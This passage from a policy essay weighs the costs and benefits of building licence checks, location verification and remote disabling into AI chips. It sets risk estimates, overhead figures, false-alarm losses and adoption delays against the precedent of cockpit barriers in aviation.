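| Yearly risk without the gate | Share of disasters a $3 billion gate must prevent | Share a $30 billion gate must prevent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | Can't pay | Can't pay |
| 0.1% | 30% | Can't pay |
| 1% | 3% | 30% |
| 10% | 0.3% | 3% |

Two people who agree about everything else will reach opposite conclusions about whether a gate is worth its cost if one puts the risk at 0.01% a year and the other at 1%. Aviation analysts can estimate risk from decades of hijackings, but there is no comparable record for AI catastrophes, so this disagreement won't be resolved soon.

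A gate's worth also depends on how many disasters it prevents, and it can stop only those that begin with a training run on gated chips. If half of all dangerous runs use such chips and the gate stops one in five of those, it prevents 10% of disasters. If the yearly risk is 1%, the gate lowers it by 0.1 percentage points, which is enough to justify a $3 billion gate but not a $30 billion one.

### What would chip controls cost?

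Nobody has built most of these controls, so the published figures are mainly guesses about what buyers would tolerate. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an extra 1–2% would be acceptable in typical circumstances, 5% if regulations required it, and 20% with strong support from the top. Aarne and Petrie give an example in which two rival blocs each supply their own security processor, so that neither has to trust the other's. They hope that going from 5% overhead to 10% in this way "would not be fatal". On $300 billion of spending and a $10 trillion loss, these figures imply:

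| Added cost | Yearly cost | Required fall in yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $3 billion | 0.03 points |
| 2% | $6 billion | 0.06 points |
| 5% | $15 billion | 0.15 points |
| 10%, with duplicated parts | $30 billion | 0.3 points |
| 20% | $60 billion | 0.6 points |

Mutual trust between two blocs therefore costs $15 billion a year in this example, five times the total cost of the 1% gate. That may be worth paying, because a gate prevents very little if China or the United States refuses to install it.

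The licence-checking blocks that Petrie proposes look much cheaper, because 10,000 of them would take up about 0.5% of an H100's area. But the cost also includes designing and testing the blocks, keeping the signing keys safe and delivering licences to millions of chips for years.

Location checks are cheaper still. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimates that the servers would cost less than $1 million for several years, though staff would cost more. In the earlier example, 600,000 chips produce 6,000 missed responses a week. If each takes an hour to investigate, the work needs about 150 full-time staff, or $30 million a year at $200,000 each. Even so, the checks would break even if they cut the yearly risk of a $10 trillion disaster by 0.0003 percentage points, a hundredth of the reduction the 1% gate needs.

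Location checks also do less. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that CSET puts their accuracy at about 20 miles at best. That is usually enough to tell which country a chip is in. CSET found that signal-delay checks caught more diverted chips per dollar than physical inspections in every simulation. It didn't estimate how many disasters each diverted chip might cause, and nobody can complete the cost-benefit calculation without that figure.

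The checks could also help by making smuggling more expensive, even if they found nothing. Jacob Feldgoise of CSET told Tavenner that these added costs could deter some smugglers, but that how many is "unknowable". Break-even analysis works well here because the checks are so cheap that a very small effect would justify them.

### Delay, false alarms and lost sales

The hardware is probably not the largest cost of most gates on chips. If a year of the world's chip time is worth the $300 billion that buyers spend on chips each year, a false alarm that stops every chip for a day wastes about $800 million. Four such days a year would more than double the cost of the 1% gate.

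Slower research could cost more than the hardware. Suppose each year's progress in AI adds $500 billion a year to the world's output, and approvals delay all of it by a week. The loss would be nearly $10 billion, three times the cost of the hardware. Some advocates of gates would count that week as a benefit because it gives safety researchers more time. The two sides therefore disagree about whether the delay is a loss, as well as about the size of its effect.

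The worst wrongful refusal would be a permanent one, caused by an attacker destroying every copy of the signing keys. Replacing four years' worth of chips would cost $1.2 trillion. A 1% chance of this each year would add $12 billion to the expected yearly cost, though Petrie's proposed safeguards should make the chance far smaller.

Suppose the gate lowers the yearly risk from 1% to 0.9%, a fall of 0.1 points. One changed assumption is then often enough to reverse the verdict:

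| Change to the example | Yearly cost | Required fall | Does the gate pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3 billion | 0.03 points | Yes |
| Four days of false alarms a year | $6.3 billion | 0.06 points | Yes |
| All progress arrives a week late | $12.6 billion | 0.13 points | No |
| 1% yearly chance of losing every key | $15 billion | 0.15 points | No |
| The disaster costs $1 trillion | $3 billion | 0.3 points | No |

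The table leaves out the sales Nvidia fears losing to customers' distrust, which are harder to classify. John Villasenor, a professor of engineering and law, told Marketplace in *Why would the US location track AI chips* (2025) that mandatory tracking could backfire if the aim is to keep America ahead in AI.

If a customer buys from a Chinese company instead of Nvidia, Nvidia loses the profit and the Chinese company gains most of it. This is a loss for the United States but mainly a transfer for the world as a whole. The switch also reduces the gate's benefit, because the customer now has chips the gate doesn't control. An American official should therefore count both the lost income and the lost protection, while an international body should count only the lost protection.

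Controls might also increase sales. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* argues that the United States could allow more exports if buyers accepted built-in checks, which would keep foreign markets open to American companies. This is persuasive where the alternative is an export ban, because selling a chip with a tracker is worth more to Nvidia than not being allowed to sell it. Where Nvidia can already sell freely, a tracker can only put customers off.

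### Should tiny chances of vast losses decide the matter?

A $10 trillion loss is a catastrophe that the world survives, but some people who want gates on AI are more worried about human extinction. Valuing eight billion lives at $10 million each puts the loss from extinction at $80 quadrillion. The $3 billion gate then breaks even if it lowers the yearly risk of extinction by about one chance in 27 million.

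When the loss is that large, the test can't separate good gates from useless ones. Someone could claim that almost any safety measure lowers the risk by one in 27 million, including many measures that nobody would take seriously. No one can tell a reduction that small from none at all, or rule out that a gate raises the risk by the same amount, perhaps by giving one government too much power over everyone else's computers.

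Extinction should still count, since a real fall of 0.03 points in its risk would be worth far more than $3 billion. But it might be sensible to ignore effects too small for anyone to argue about with evidence. Someone who wants a gate would then have to describe a particular way a training run could cause a disaster, and show where in that sequence an approver would notice and refuse. If the gate is worth its cost with the smaller loss of $10 trillion, the argument about extinction is unnecessary.

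Stewart and Mueller argue that governments should normally be neutral towards risk, treating a 1% chance of losing $50 billion like a certain loss of $500 million, because a government can absorb losses that would ruin an individual. This reasoning works for a hijacked airliner, since a large country can pay for the damage and recover. It is much weaker for a loss of $10 trillion, and it fails for extinction, which would leave nobody to absorb the loss. Some extra caution about AI is therefore reasonable, even for someone who thinks the United States spent too much on air marshals.

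That caution doesn't automatically favour a gate on chips, because the same $3 billion a year could pay for 15,000 inspectors at $200,000 each, or for a great deal of safety research. A gate that passes the test when considered alone may still be a worse use of the money than one of these.

### Who pays and who benefits?

A gate can be worth its cost to the world but not to anyone who has to pay for it. A company with 10,000 chips would pay about $3 million for the 1% gate but get only a tiny share of the protection, because people who have never bought a chip would benefit equally. Few companies would pay voluntarily, so somebody has to make them. rebuilding.tech says its plan needs no additional government spending, but this mostly means that chipmakers and their customers would pay.

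Gates that are worth their cost still tend to be adopted late and only in part, as the folding cockpit barriers show. The barriers easily passed Stewart and Mueller's test, and Congress had told the FAA to require them by October 2019. The FAA did so only in 2023, in *Installation and Operation of Flightdeck Installed Physical Secondary Barriers*, and only for newly made passenger aircraft. Pilots' unions wanted barriers on older aircraft too, but the trade group Airlines for America objected.

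United Airlines also wanted the FAA to make manufacturers responsible for meeting the deadline, since airlines don't control how soon a design is ready. Manufacturers and airlines asked for three years to comply instead of two. FlightGlobal reported that the FAA moved the deadline from August 2025 to August 2026 at the airlines' request, and that the airline Horizon then asked for another year.

Barriers that cost about $30,000 an aircraft have taken more than six years longer than Congress intended. Chipmakers have more money than airlines and more to lose, and they have already called tracking "burdensome" in a letter that Transformer quotes. A realistic estimate of a chip gate's benefits should therefore allow for several years with no benefit.

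The mismatch between costs and benefits is even greater across countries. The exporting country risks lost sales, while the importing country risks having its chips stopped. Both would gain if the gate prevented a global disaster.

### Building the lock before anyone needs it

The strongest economic argument for acting early is that chips take a long time to replace. Petrie and Aarne estimate that if a government waited until it was sure of the danger, chips with controls would take another 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace the older ones in frontier AI.

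Petrie gives an example of a discovery that might convince governments of the danger. A leading laboratory could find that a common way of developing AI produces systems that seek power and can design biological weapons. If chips already had an off-switch, governments could act on the discovery at once.

Whether this insurance is cheap depends on how likely such a discovery is. Suppose chipmakers install an unused gate for ten years at $3 billion a year, or $30 billion in all. Suppose governments then learn that AI carries a 1% yearly risk of a $10 trillion disaster, which the gate would halve. Every year without the gate now costs $50 billion in expected losses. The value of having built it early is that sum, times the years saved, times the chance that the discovery happens at all:

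| Chance of the discovery | Value if early building saves 3.7 years | Value if it saves 7.9 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | $9 billion | $20 billion |
| 1 in 10 | $19 billion | $40 billion |
| 1 in 5 | $37 billion | $79 billion |

At one chance in five, building early is worth more than $30 billion whether replacing the chips would be slow or fast. At one in ten, it pays only if replacement would be slow, and at one in 20 it doesn't pay.

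The figures also depend on governments having no alternative in the meantime. Petrie and Aarne think it may be possible to add a licence check to existing chips through new firmware. This check would be easier to break than the purpose-built gate, but if it were half as effective, it would halve every value in the table. Building early would then be worth the cost only in the bottom right-hand corner.

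The opposing argument is that a lock left unused at first will eventually be used, much as Nvidia's monitoring tool did not stay optional. Once every chip has a lock that can stop it from working, a government in a trade dispute only has to sign an order to use it, whereas before it would have needed years of engineering.

One possible compromise is to install only part of the system. Petrie and Aarne point out that checking what chips have done requires an enclosure that shows signs of tampering, while enforcing rules against a determined owner requires one that can also disable the chip. A government could start with the first kind, which gives nobody the power to switch off a customer's data centre. If it later wanted that power, it would have to wait for another generation of chips.
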